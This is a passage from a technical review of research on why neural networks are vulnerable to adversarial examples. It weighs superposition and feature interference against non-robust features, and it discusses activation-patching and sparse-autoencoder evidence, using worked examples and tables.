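In both sets of results, accuracy falls with every increase in superposition. The replicators attribute the higher figures for two units to longer training (20,000 steps instead of 5,000). With five units, they ran PGD with random starting points, larger steps and several restarts. The original paper describes the restarts, but its released code lacked them. The stronger attack probably explains why accuracy was 17 points lower with two classes per unit.

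Having more classes could also make a classifier easier to fool, even without any overlap, because there are more wrong answers it could give. But in the table, the original model kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes in five units and only 11.1% with eight classes in two units, which suggests that most of the difference comes from crowding.

Stevinson and colleagues also report no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts when there were as many units as classes, although accuracy in the table is below 100% in that case. The two results may rest on different definitions. An attack counts as successful only if it leaves the correct label unchanged, while the accuracy figure may also count perturbations that change the correct label by giving another class the most evidence.

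They also kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs. The replicators added a comparison of individual class pairs, in which attacks succeeded more often where the class directions interfered more. Together with the table, these results are good evidence that overlap causes vulnerability in this task.

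Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The claim of sufficiency applies to the tasks they built, and even there the amount of vulnerability varies a lot. Older examples show that superposition isn't necessary. The logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled on 3s and 7s has a single output direction, so no two class directions could overlap. The dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li make a network vulnerable even when its patterns are at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Interference may matter most in networks with little capacity.

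### Why an attack may work on a second model

Interference could also explain when a perturbation transfers from one model to another. If the second model's feature directions are a rotated copy of the first model's, the dot products between features are the same in both models, and so is the best perturbation of the input. If the second model arranges its features differently, a change that helped the attack on the first model may hinder the attack on the second.

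Stevinson and colleagues varied the training data to influence the arrangement of features. In one version, the inputs were active independently. In another, pairs of inputs were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighboring classes were often active together. For each version, they trained ten models from different random starting weights and compared all 45 pairs of models.

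| Training data | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 units) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because they exploit useful patterns that different networks learn from the same data. In the interference explanation, the shared data lead the networks to arrange their features in the same way, and the attack exploits that arrangement. Both explanations could be true of real networks. Interference would also fit Nakkiran's perturbations, since an attack that depends on one network's overlaps should fail on others, but nobody has shown that his perturbations work this way.

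The replication confirmed that similarity and transfer rise together, but its figures for paired and ring data differed from the originals, which the replicators attribute to different settings. Stevinson and colleagues also propose that features often active together move to right angles, where they interfere least, but in the replication this happened only when the model had enough units. When units were scarce, the paired features turned towards each other until they shared a direction. Elhage and colleagues had described both outcomes in their own models.

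### A 3 and a 0 that combine into a 5

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, security researchers Wilkinson and Anley of NCC Group tested interference between features that a small network had learned from real images of handwritten digits. The network's first layer computes up to 128 features from the pixels and feeds them into two branches. One branch passes the features directly to a final layer that classifies the digit. The other compresses them into two units and expands them back to 128 before passing them to the same final layer. Because the branches share their first and final layers, any difference between their answers must come from the compression.

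The squeeze did little harm on ordinary test images. Accuracy was 95.81% in the direct branch and 94.34% in the other, even though nearly 40 active features shared the two units. Wilkinson and Anley then plotted the feature directions and found that the features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. An image with features of both a 3 and a 0 should therefore look like a 5 after the squeeze.

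The first test image was the sum of the image that most strongly activates one feature of a 0 and the image that does the same for a feature of a 3. The squeezed branch classified the sum strongly as a 5, while the direct branch gave no digit a high score. The second was a mixture of a 3 and a 0, drawn by hand using only black and white pixels. Before the squeeze, three features were active, one for 0 and two for 3. After it, four features for 5 had become active, and the squeezed branch again classified the image as a 5.

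This clearly shows that interference can switch on the features of an absent class and determine the label. Because both branches start from the same features, the 5 can't have come from faint traces of a 5 in the picture. However, these pictures are strange, visible mixtures, not photographs with changes too small to notice. Representing nearly 40 features with two units is also extreme. Wilkinson and Anley do not claim that ordinary adversarial perturbations work this way.

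They examined whether overlaps disappear in wider layers, using the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with up to about 1,000 hidden units. They measured each feature's largest overlap with any other feature. On average, this overlap fell to about 0.14 as the layer grew, then rose to about 0.21 somewhere between 256 and 512 units. They have no convincing explanation for the rise. The number of features the model learned grew in proportion to the number of units, so a wider layer held more features without giving each one more room.

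Wilkinson and Anley also measured overlaps in a larger model, Google's language model Gemma 2, using a published sparse autoencoder. On average, a feature's largest overlap with another feature was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. Four of those 27 neighbours, all active at full strength, could together produce as large a reading as the feature itself. But some of these features probably overlap because they have related meanings, and Wilkinson and Anley did not separate such pairs from unrelated ones. The autoencoder may also have split single features into several similar ones, which would make the overlaps look larger than they are.

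## Interference between overlapping features in trained image classifiers

The full list of features is known for toy models but not for networks trained on photographs, so researchers have used two indirect methods. Some force a real network to represent known classes with too few units. Others estimate the amount of superposition from how well a sparse autoencoder reproduces the network's activations.

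### Ten classes in two units

Stevinson and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. In the 2026 version of their paper, they trained a 12-layer ViT on CIFAR-10 with an extra narrow layer just before the class scores. One linear step compresses the network's 384 final activations into m units, and another computes the ten class scores from those units. If m = 2, the network has to represent ten classes as directions in a plane, so most of them overlap.

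They then checked whether the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack. If an attack moves the narrow layer's activations by Δh, the score of class c changes by

w_c · Δh

where w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c. This gives one profile of the attack, with a number for each class. A second profile records how strongly the perturbation to the image raises or lowers each class. Stevinson and colleagues computed the correlation between the two profiles and left out the original class and the target class, which any successful attack has to change.

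| Units in the narrow layer | ViT, clean images | ViT under PGD | Correlation, ViT | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The ViT results are for a budget of 2 brightness levels. The correlation falls as the layer widens in all three networks, so the pattern doesn't depend on one architecture. (An MLP-Mixer works on patches, like a ViT, but has neither convolutions nor attention.) The drop is smaller with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the ViT's correlation falls from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. A larger budget also makes the drop smaller. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, the correlation falls from 0.78 with two units to 0.30 with ten.

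Geometry explains much of the fall in correlation. For ResNet-50, the average size of the overlap between class directions is 0.60 with two units and 0.12 with ten. If this measure is the average absolute cosine, both values are almost exactly what the most even arrangements would give. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have an average of 0.61. With ten units, the classes can all be equally far apart, and each pair has a cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11. In that arrangement, moving from one class towards another leaves every other class's score unchanged, because each of them overlaps equally with both. That leaves no side effects to predict, so we should expect a low correlation in the ten-unit layer.

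### An attack that turns a truck into a car

In one of their examples, an attack that makes the network label a truck as a car suppresses the truck class and amplifies the car class. The formula shows how a single movement can do both. Suppose a layer of only two units represents four of the classes with the invented directions below. The attack moves the activations along the car direction minus the truck direction, which is (0.4, −0.8).

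| Class | Direction | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | +0.4 |
| Truck | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 |
| Ship | (0, 1) | −0.8 |
| Frog | (0, −1) | +0.8 |

The gap between the car and truck scores closes by 0.8. As in the toy classifier, half of that comes from evidence gained for the car and half from evidence lost for the truck. The unintended effects are larger. The ship score falls by twice as much as the truck score, and the frog score rises by twice as much as the car score.

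If the frog score had started close to the car score, the network would have answered "frog". Stevinson and colleagues similarly note that in a targeted attack, the best movement for overtaking the original class may not be enough if a third class scores higher than the target. The attacker may then have to choose a different movement, which need not be split evenly between weakening the original class and strengthening the target.

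### Wider layers are still vulnerable

If interference in the narrow layer were the main reason these networks fail, widening the layer should protect them. The 2025 version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* seemed to show this. Stevinson and colleagues trained a six-layer ViT, froze it, replaced its last layer with a narrow one and trained only the new part. Accuracy on clean images was 54% with two units and 81% with ten, so they divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. This ratio fell as the layer became narrower. Attacks also transferred more often between networks with narrower layers.

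The 2026 experiment trains all the layers together, and the relation to accuracy under attack disappears. Going from two units to ten raises this accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, and as a share of clean accuracy, it falls from 20% to 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability isn't a general effect of the low capacity of a narrow layer. As the layer widens from two units to ten, accuracy on images with ordinary blur, noise and weather effects rises from 50.2% to 77.2%, roughly in step with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stays low. Their conclusion seems right, but the same figures also count against interference in this layer as the main cause, because the overlaps shrink with width and the network stays just as easy to fool. The experiment is good evidence that overlaps shape which classes an attack moves, but poor evidence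 that they determine whether the attack succeeds.

Two things could hide a real effect. Accuracy under attack is close to the 10% expected from guessing, so a weaker attack might reveal a difference. The extra units also widen only one layer, so an attacker could still exploit overlaps in the 12 layers before it, where nobody knows the features.

Freezing the ViT keeps the earlier layers the same across widths, so any change in robustness must come from the new part. Training everything together is closer to how people build classifiers, but it allows the earlier layers to differ between widths.

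### Models without a narrow layer

A layer of two units is an artificial constraint, but Stevinson and colleagues report that superposition also appeared in models without a narrow layer. These models were trained with ordinary weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Presumably, features that share directions can incur a smaller penalty than features that each have their own. The finding makes interference more plausible in ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that attacks depend on overlapping features.

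The 2025 version includes a more direct comparison. Stevinson and colleagues made adversarial images for the network with the narrow layer and tested them on the original ViT, which had an ordinary last layer. The ViT's class scores moved in a similar pattern, but its label did not change. They take this as a sign that the perturbations aren't just an artefact of the narrow layer, and that compression turns a harmless shift into an error. However, their attack stopped as soon as it changed the narrow network's answer, and a perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may fail on another just because the second has larger margins.

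The arrangement of the classes also depends on training. When the ViT was trained only on CIFAR-10, similar classes such as cats and dogs were close together in every run. Stevinson and colleagues think this happens because the same pairs are hard for the network to tell apart each time. When they started from a ViT already trained on about 14 million other photographs, accuracy was near 100%, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run. So the overlap in the weaker networks may be due partly to real difficulty in separating classes and only partly to arbitrary packing.

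To test a large network with no narrow layer, the researchers used the image half of a CLIP model and sparse autoencoders already published for it. They made 10,000 successful attacks on images the model had classified correctly, then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

| Accuracy with the reconstruction in place | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
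| Clean images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Images with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The model almost always gave the reconstructed images the same wrong labels, so the reconstructions kept whatever made it fail. This partly addresses the concern that an autoencoder trained on ordinary images can't describe attacked ones, at least for this model. It doesn't show whether the attack strengthened features through interference or more directly, because the autoencoder measures only each feature's strength.

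### Does a lower reconstruction error mean less superposition?

Elhage and colleagues measured superposition in toy models by adding up squared weights. Bereska and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, where multiplying the weights by a constant could give it any value. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis therefore used a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition.

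They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three on attacked images with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. On each network they trained autoencoders that could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. At each of these limits, the more robust networks had a lower reconstruction error. (The four stages they describe have 256 to 2,048 channels, which is standard for a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has 64 to 512, so either the text contains a mistake or they used an unusual version.)

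Gorton and Lewis give three reasons why superposition should raise an autoencoder's error. An autoencoder of fixed size has more features to learn, more of them are active on each image, and their overlaps make it harder to separate a strong feature from its neighbours. They say they can't think of any change in a network besides less superposition that would lower the error. They also argue that predicting a surprising result counts in favour of the superposition account, even if someone later finds another explanation.

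At least one other plausible change, the concentration of variance in fewer features, can lower an autoencoder's error without changing how much the features overlap. For example, two layers of 100 units could each have 100 features at right angles, so that neither has any superposition. In layer A, every feature contributes equally to every image. In layer B, ten features account for 90% of the variance and the other 90 share the remaining 10%. An autoencoder limited to 32 features misses 68% of the variance in layer A but only 7.6% in layer B, about a ninth as much.

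Adversarial training might well make activations more like those of layer B. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, this training removes dense mixtures of weak patterns, and in Elimadi's toy models it removed the weakest features. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which corrects for differences in overall scale but doesn't by itself spread the variance evenly over all directions.

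A controlled study of a language model suggests that this can happen in practice. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) started from one copy of GPT-2 Small and trained it further on the same billion tokens, either normally or with small adversarial changes to the model's internal representation of each word. An autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower on the adversarially trained model's activations, and the ranges from three training runs did not overlap. With the activations put on a common scale, the gap was about 12%.

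Elimadi also measured how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. Across seven models, it generally fell faster in those that resisted attacks better. Elimadi uses this to show that the simpler activations aren't an artefact of the autoencoder. The result also means that adversarial training changed the property that separates layer A from layer B. The study doesn't measure superposition, so it doesn't show how much of the lower error comes from fewer overlaps.

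Simpler activations didn't reliably mean a simpler computation either. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, Elimadi searched for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced a given share of the model's normal behaviour.

| Share of behaviour reproduced | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
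| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Whether the robust model looks simpler depends on how closely the connections have to match the full model. The study tested GPT-2 with changes to word representations, which differ from faint changes to a photograph given to an image classifier. Still, its results are a reason not to treat simplicity on one convenient measure as proof of simplicity on another.

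Gorton and Lewis's result is still some evidence for the superposition account, which predicts it. A sharper test would rescale the activations to equal variance in every direction before training the autoencoders. If the robust networks kept their advantage, a difference in how the variance is spread could no longer explain it.

### A count of features that partly disagrees

Bereska and colleagues also used autoencoders on a ResNet-18, but they estimated the effective number of features per unit instead of the error. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this number fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the last two stages. The rise was smaller when they cut the network to half or a quarter of its usual width, consistent with their results on small networks with little capacity.

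The two ResNet results may both be right. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 only ten, and in Bereska and colleagues' smaller experiments, harder tasks also reduced the number of features. The measures also differ, and an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer more accurately even when the layer's activity is spread over more of the autoencoder's features.

Part of the rise could come from the attacked images rather than from a change in the network. Bereska and colleagues estimated the trend from clean and attacked images together, and they used stronger attacks on the networks they had trained against stronger attacks.

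### Deep, narrow networks

Huang and colleagues (2022) found that deep, narrow networks were harder to fool than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Critics of the superposition account have raised this as an objection, because if superposition causes vulnerability and is greater in narrow layers, the deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool.

Some argue that narrow layers need not mean more superposition. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of units, they average the same number of features per unit. Others respond that this depends on whether superposition describes a whole network or one layer. A layer with fewer units must pack more into each unit to carry the same amount of information about an image.

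Suppose a network needs 600 features and has 1,000 units, arranged as either two layers of 500 or ten layers of 100. If each feature exists in only one layer, both networks have 0.6 features per unit. If every layer has to carry all 600, the two-layer network has 1.2 features per unit and the ten-layer network has 6. Real networks are probably somewhere in between, since a later layer needs some of what earlier layers computed but can discard the rest.

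Matching the number of parameters makes the prediction even less clear. One set of connections between two layers of 100 units has 10,000 weights, and so do four sets between layers of 50. The narrow design therefore gets 200 units from the same number of weights that gives the wide design 100. If features spread out over the whole network, the narrow design would have less superposition than the wide one, and the result of Huang and colleagues would match the account's prediction.

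Depth also affects robustness in other ways. For example, it can give a perturbation more layers in which to grow. For these reasons, comparing whole architectures doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment on one layer tests the objection more directly, and its flat accuracy under attack is stronger evidence against the superposition account than the result about depth.

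### Superposition and non-robust features

The superposition account is about how a network stores features, while the non-robust-feature account of Ilyas and colleagues is about which patterns the training images contain. Both could be true, but they lead to different predictions in some cases. The table is original analysis and treats each account as if it were the only explanation.

| Situation | If superposition is the cause | If non-robust features are the cause |
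|---|---|---|
| The network has room to keep all features apart | Attacks become much harder | Attacks still work, because the useful faint patterns are still there |
| A perturbation aimed at "cat" | Raises features that happen to overlap with "cat" in this network | Adds patterns that go with cats in clean images |
| Two networks learn the same patterns but arrange them differently | Attacks transfer poorly | Attacks transfer well |
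| A much wider network trained on attacked images | Recovers most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training | Still loses accuracy, because it can't use the faint patterns |

Attacks on the toy classifier failed completely once it had as many units as classes, but a ViT with a ten-unit layer for ten classes was only 13.8% accurate under attack. This favours non-robust features as the explanation for the ViT's vulnerability, unless the important overlaps are in its earlier layers.

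The relabelling experiment also supports the non-robust features account, since a new network learned to classify clean images from perturbations alone. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This explains the result only if the combinations are related to the target class. If "grille" overlaps with "cat" by chance in one network, training a second network to call images with a faint grille "cat" won't help it recognise real cats. The reply is more convincing if features overlap because they are related, as cats and dogs seem to be in the narrow ViT. But then the perturbation contains real evidence, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

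Perturbations that fool only one network, such as Nakkiran's, are easier to explain by superposition. The ViTs pretrained on other photographs would make a good test because they all recognize the same classes well, but each arranges them in a different order. If superposition is the main cause, attacks on narrow versions of these networks should transfer poorly.

Some failures occur because a network's calculation needs very precise inputs, not because of overlapping features or faint patterns in the data. In the 2025 version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues studied a small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a third. It represents the numbers as sine and cosine waves at a few frequencies, in directions at right angles. The network was always right on normal inputs, but a small perturbation at those frequencies changed its answer. None of the attacks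 worked on networks that had learned other frequencies.

The two accounts could also be compatible. Elimadi proposes, based on toy models, that adversarial training drops non-robust features. If this also happens in real networks, less superposition would be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. Elimadi suggests using sparse autoencoders to check for this.

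## What interventions on activations can and cannot settle

Feature counts, reconstruction errors and probe accuracies describe how activations differ between a clean image and an attacked one, or between two networks. To find out whether a particular difference caused the wrong label, a researcher has to change the activations directly and see how the network's answer changes.

### Why a difference in activations does not show a cause

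An attack can change many activations that have no effect on the label. Suppose a layer has three units, a, b and c, and the later layers compute the margin as 2a − b, which does not depend on c.

| | a | b | c | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Attacked image | 3 | 7 | 21 | −1 |

Returning b to 2 restores the margin to 4, while returning c to 1 leaves it at −1. A picture of this layer would still draw attention to c, because c changed four times as much as b. Probes can mislead in a similar way, because the later layers may not use the information that a probe detects.

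Liao and colleagues' pixel-trained denoiser showed that making the difference smaller doesn't necessarily repair the label either. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* reports the same problem for five classifiers and three attacks. In most cases, the Euclidean distance from the clean activations rose steeply in the final fully connected layer, while the cosine distance disappeared there.

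### Swapping in both directions

Activation swapping, or activation patching, replaces some of a network's activations in one run with those from another run. We can divide the network at a chosen layer into a first part, A, which computes that layer's activations, and a second part, B, which computes the class scores from them. The clean image gives h = A(x), and the attacked image gives h′ = A(x + δ). For any set of units S, there are two possible mixtures:

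- **Adversarial into clean:** h′ for the units in S and h for all the others.
- **Clean into adversarial:** h for the units in S and h′ for all the others.

Part B then computes a label from the mixture. The first swap tests whether the changes in S are enough to cause the error when everything else is clean. The second tests whether undoing those changes restores the correct label when everything else is still adversarial.

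These tests can give different answers. Suppose an attack changes two units, P and Q, and a researcher swaps only P:

| What causes the error | Adversarial P in the clean run | Clean P in the adversarial run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the change in P | Wrong label | Right label |
| Either change is enough alone | Wrong label | Wrong label |
| Both changes together | Right label | Right label |
| Only the change in Q | Right label | Wrong label |

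The first swap gives the same result for the first and second rows, and the second swap gives the same result for the first and third, so neither swap is enough on its own to tell the rows apart. Swapping a whole layer is uninformative if the later layers depend only on that layer, because part B then repeats the other run.

Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, inserted clean activations into a network that recognises spoken words, after a small change in the timing of its input had altered its answer. Dikmen concludes that a successful repair shows the clean activations are sufficient to restore the decision, but doesn't show that only those activations could have done so or that the error began where they were inserted. He also reports separately how often inserting clean activations restores the original answer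 and how often it restores the correct one, because the original answer may have been wrong.

### Three channels in the first layer

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced whole channels (feature maps) in the first convolutional layer of clean runs with adversarial ones. They used only test images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy before each swap was 100%. Most of their attacks used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

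| Network and images | Channels in the layer | Channels swapped | Fall in accuracy for the most damaging choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | 7 | More than 70 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | Up to 19 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | Up to 98 points |
| EfficientNetV2, ten ImageNet classes | 32 | 4 | More than 50 points |

Most of the 560 ways to choose three channels out of 16 barely affected the ResNet-20. The 98-point fall is the worst case, and it left accuracy at about 2%. If the swap had only removed information about the class, accuracy should have fallen only to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The three channels must have pushed the network away from the right answer, even though the other 13 carried their clean activations.

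We can't tell from this whether the three channels gained spurious activity or lost useful activity, because the swap transferred both kinds of change at once. Coppola and Lee also didn't swap in activations from images with random noise, which would have shown whether these channels are sensitive to any disturbance.

Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment on the ResNet-20 with the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. For these attacks, accuracy fell as sharply as it had with the first attack only when they swapped almost all the channels. Yet the combinations that changed the class scores most were largely the same for all three attacks. They conclude that the attacks affect the network in different ways, but that the same channels are most vulnerable to all three.

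The number of adversarial channels needed to change the label may simply reflect how far each attack lowers the margin. Carlini and Wagner's attack and HopSkipJump both look for small perturbations, which may only just change the label, while Auto-PGD keeps increasing the loss within a fixed budget. Suppose all 16 channels contribute equally and their effects add up. If an attack lowers the margin from 2 to −0.1, each channel contributes about 0.13, and the label changes only when all 16 are adversarial. If a stronger attack lowers the margin to −20, each channel contributes about 1.4, and any two are enough. The two attacks could therefore work in the same way and still give very different results in this test.

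Vulnerable channels also tended to come from kernels whose weights had a larger L2 norm. Coppola and Lee suggest that large weights may cause the vulnerability by enlarging the noise. But in a ReLU network, we could double a kernel and its offset and halve all the weights applied to its channel. This would double the kernel's norm without changing any of the network's answers, even after a swap, so the norm can't be the cause by itself. Perhaps training produces large kernels in channels that the network relies on heavily, and that reliance would also make changes to those channels more damaging.

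### One feature map in GoogLeNet

Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, made the opposite swap in a 2024 project for a Stanford computer-vision course. They put clean activations into adversarial runs of GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 57 convolutional layers, some of them in parallel. They used 256 ImageNet photographs and PGD attacks with random target labels, and patched one feature map at a time. To measure the repair, they computed

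patch effect = (D_patched − D_attacked) / (D_clean − D_attacked)

where D is the score of the original label minus the score of the target. A patch effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the gap between the two scores.

For each image, one feature map usually had a much larger patch effect than average. In the main example, the average patch effect was 0.002, but one map near the end of the network reached 0.208. Across all the images, the best map's patch effect was about 0.20 above the average.

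An effect of this size usually wouldn't be enough to restore the label. For example, if D is 10 on the clean image and −15 on the attacked one, a patch effect of 0.2 raises it only to −10, and the original label overtakes the target only when the effect exceeds 0.6. Rathi and Yu write that patching single maps or small groups can recover the original prediction, but they don't report how often this happened. In one case, the attack made the network label a wooden spoon as an ox with 99.94% confidence, and patching a small group of maps restored "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence.

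They found such groups by starting with the whole network and discarding every map whose patch effect was too small. Most groups had only two or three maps, and the largest had 11. Patching a whole group had an average effect of 0.261, only slightly better than patching the best single map.

They had hoped to find one map or one group that responded to adversarial images in general. To see what determined the best map, they also attacked one photograph with 256 different targets and 256 photographs with the same target.

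| Attacked images | Different best maps | Average gain from the best map |
|---|---|---|
| 256 photographs, random targets | 184 | 0.200 |
| One photograph, 256 targets | 54 | 0.317 |
| 256 photographs, one target | 87 | 0.179 |

The second row would show a single map if the best map depended only on the photograph, and the third row would if it depended only on the target. Both numbers are much greater than one but well below 184, so both the photograph and the target seem to matter. This makes a defence that always repairs the same few units less likely to work.

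Of the 256 best maps in the first experiment, 254 were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu infer that PGD exploits late layers, whereas Bakiskan and colleagues and Siddiqui and Breuel found early layers especially important when they retrained parts of a network. Coppola and Lee also showed that a few first-layer channels can be enough to cause an error. These results are compatible because restoring one of GoogLeNet's 64 first-layer maps leaves the other 63 adversarial, and those may be enough to cause the error. A late map combines the effects of many earlier ones, so restoring it undoes more of the attack. The layer where restoring a single map works best may therefore be far from the layer where the error began.

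The paper is a student project that has not been peer-reviewed, and it covers one small network and one attack. GoogLeNet misclassified about 66 of the 256 photographs before any attack, so a perfect repair would have restored a wrong answer in those cases.

### Attributing vulnerability to a layer

Retraining and swapping both depend on the rest of the network, so they don't measure the vulnerability of a layer by itself. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, tried to avoid this by asking how well any classifier could do using only the layer's output. If an attacker can make two images of different classes produce exactly the same output, no later layer can tell them apart. For a network f up to the chosen layer and two images u and v, the smallest budget that allows this is

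ε(u, v) = min over ũ, ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ) of max(‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖)

where ũ and ṽ are the perturbed images.

Consider two "images" of two numbers each, u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Without any layer, the attacker has to move both to their midpoint, which takes a budget of 6.02. A ReLU applied to each number turns negative values into 0, so the attacker can instead move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), which both become (4, 0) after the ReLU. Each move has a length of only 5, so the ReLU has made the two images easier to confuse.

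A one-to-one layer never gives the same output for two different inputs. To make the outputs match, the attacker has to make the two images identical, which requires the same budget as with no layer. The method therefore treats every one-to-one layer as perfectly robust, even one that greatly amplifies small changes, because a later layer could in principle reverse the amplification.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that the first linear layer and the ReLU after it both reduced the best achievable robustness of small, fully connected networks that distinguish two kinds of digits or clothing. Narrower networks did worse. The first layer of a convolutional network, before its ReLU, did not reduce the best achievable robustness, because its output contains far more numbers than the image.

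Wang and Cullina (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* that hidden layers in convolutional networks are usually much larger than the input, so the older method gives no information about how individual layers contribute. They add a random linear projection that compresses the layer's output into fewer numbers, then look for pairs of images with the same compressed output.

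An invented example shows why this helps. Two images from different classes differ by 10 in their second number and not at all in their first. Layer F leaves both numbers unchanged, and layer G multiplies the first by 100. Both layers are one-to-one, so the older method gives them the same budget of 5. If the projection adds the two outputs together, the attacker needs a budget of about 3.5 to make the sums equal after F but only 0.05 after G, because G amplifies small changes to the first number enough to close the gap.

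The answer now depends on the projection, so layers are comparable only if their projections are similar. The answer also describes how well a layer's output suits robust classification, not how the trained network uses that output. A trained network can fail even when its hidden layers separate the two classes well, because later layers can map that output to the wrong class.

*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that if part of a network resists attacks, the remaining layers are guaranteed to as well, provided that each depends on that part strongly enough. Layers are therefore hard to judge separately, because the guarantee depends on the connections between them as well as on the robust part.

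### Activations that no image would produce

Mixing clean and adversarial activations may put the network in a state that no real image produces. Suppose two channels, u and v, are always equal, and a later unit outputs ReLU(u − v − 1). Both channels are 5 on the clean image and 8 on the attacked one, so the unit outputs 0 both times. If a researcher changes only u to its attacked value, the unit receives 8 and 5 and outputs 2. If this changed the label, the change in u would seem to be a sufficient cause, even though the attack never activates this unit.

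Rathi and Yu's last experiment partly avoids this problem. They adjusted the attacked image to move the best feature map's activations towards their clean values, rather than patching the map directly, so all the other activations also came from a real input. GoogLeNet classified 21.86% of the adjusted images correctly, compared with 0% before the adjustment. However, they didn't try the same procedure with randomly chosen maps, so some of these repairs could have come from disturbing the attack in general.

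Later layers can also compensate for a swap. A unit might output the larger of two cat signals, 4 and 3. If a swap reduces the first signal to 0, the output falls only from 4 to 3, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first signal hardly matters, even though the network normally relies on it.

Results also depend on the choice of directions, because a unit that mixes several features can't show what happened to each one, as in the cat and dog example. They depend on the measure of success too. Rathi and Yu used differences between class scores because a probability already near zero can barely fall, which can hide units that harm the correct answer.

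Findings from one network may not apply to another, even one with the same design. Dikmen compared two spiking speech networks trained from different random starting points. Their accuracies were similar, but small timing changes altered one network's answers about five times as often as the other's, and four recordings accounted for most of the gap. In his main network, five of 100 recordings produced 93% of the harmful changes. An average over many images could similarly hide a few unusual cases, so a swapping study should also report results for individual images.

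The choice of attack also matters. In *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, attacks on a single layer had little effect on most of the other layers, so swapping activations at one depth could undo one attack but do little against another.

### Swapping only the increases or only the decreases

Neither Coppola and Lee nor Rathi and Yu separated added activity from lost activity. The closest published tests change the image rather than the activations. For example, Xu and colleagues removed the perturbation region by region. For a photograph of a Japanese spaniel, the regions that mainly raised the target class's score were in different places when the target changed. But removing part of a perturbation can undo both increases and decreases in hidden-layer activity, so this test doesn't separate them either.

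*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) hid the parts of attacked images that best supported the wrong label. The network's original answer returned in 40.64% of 5,000 cases and was always among its top five answers. This suggests that evidence for the original answer often survives the attack, but the mask hides parts of the photograph as well as the noise, so masking doesn't isolate the activity that the attack added.

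The following test is an original, unpublished proposal. At a layer that follows a ReLU, we divide the activation change into its positive and negative parts:

h′ = h + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻

Δ⁺ contains every increase, with 0 for units that did not increase. Δ⁻ contains every decrease in the same way. We then run the later layers on the clean activations with only the increases, with only the decreases, and with both. For a successful attack on a correctly classified image, there are four possible outcomes:

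| Increases only | Decreases only | Both | Meaning at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Added activity causes the error, as in the overpowering account |
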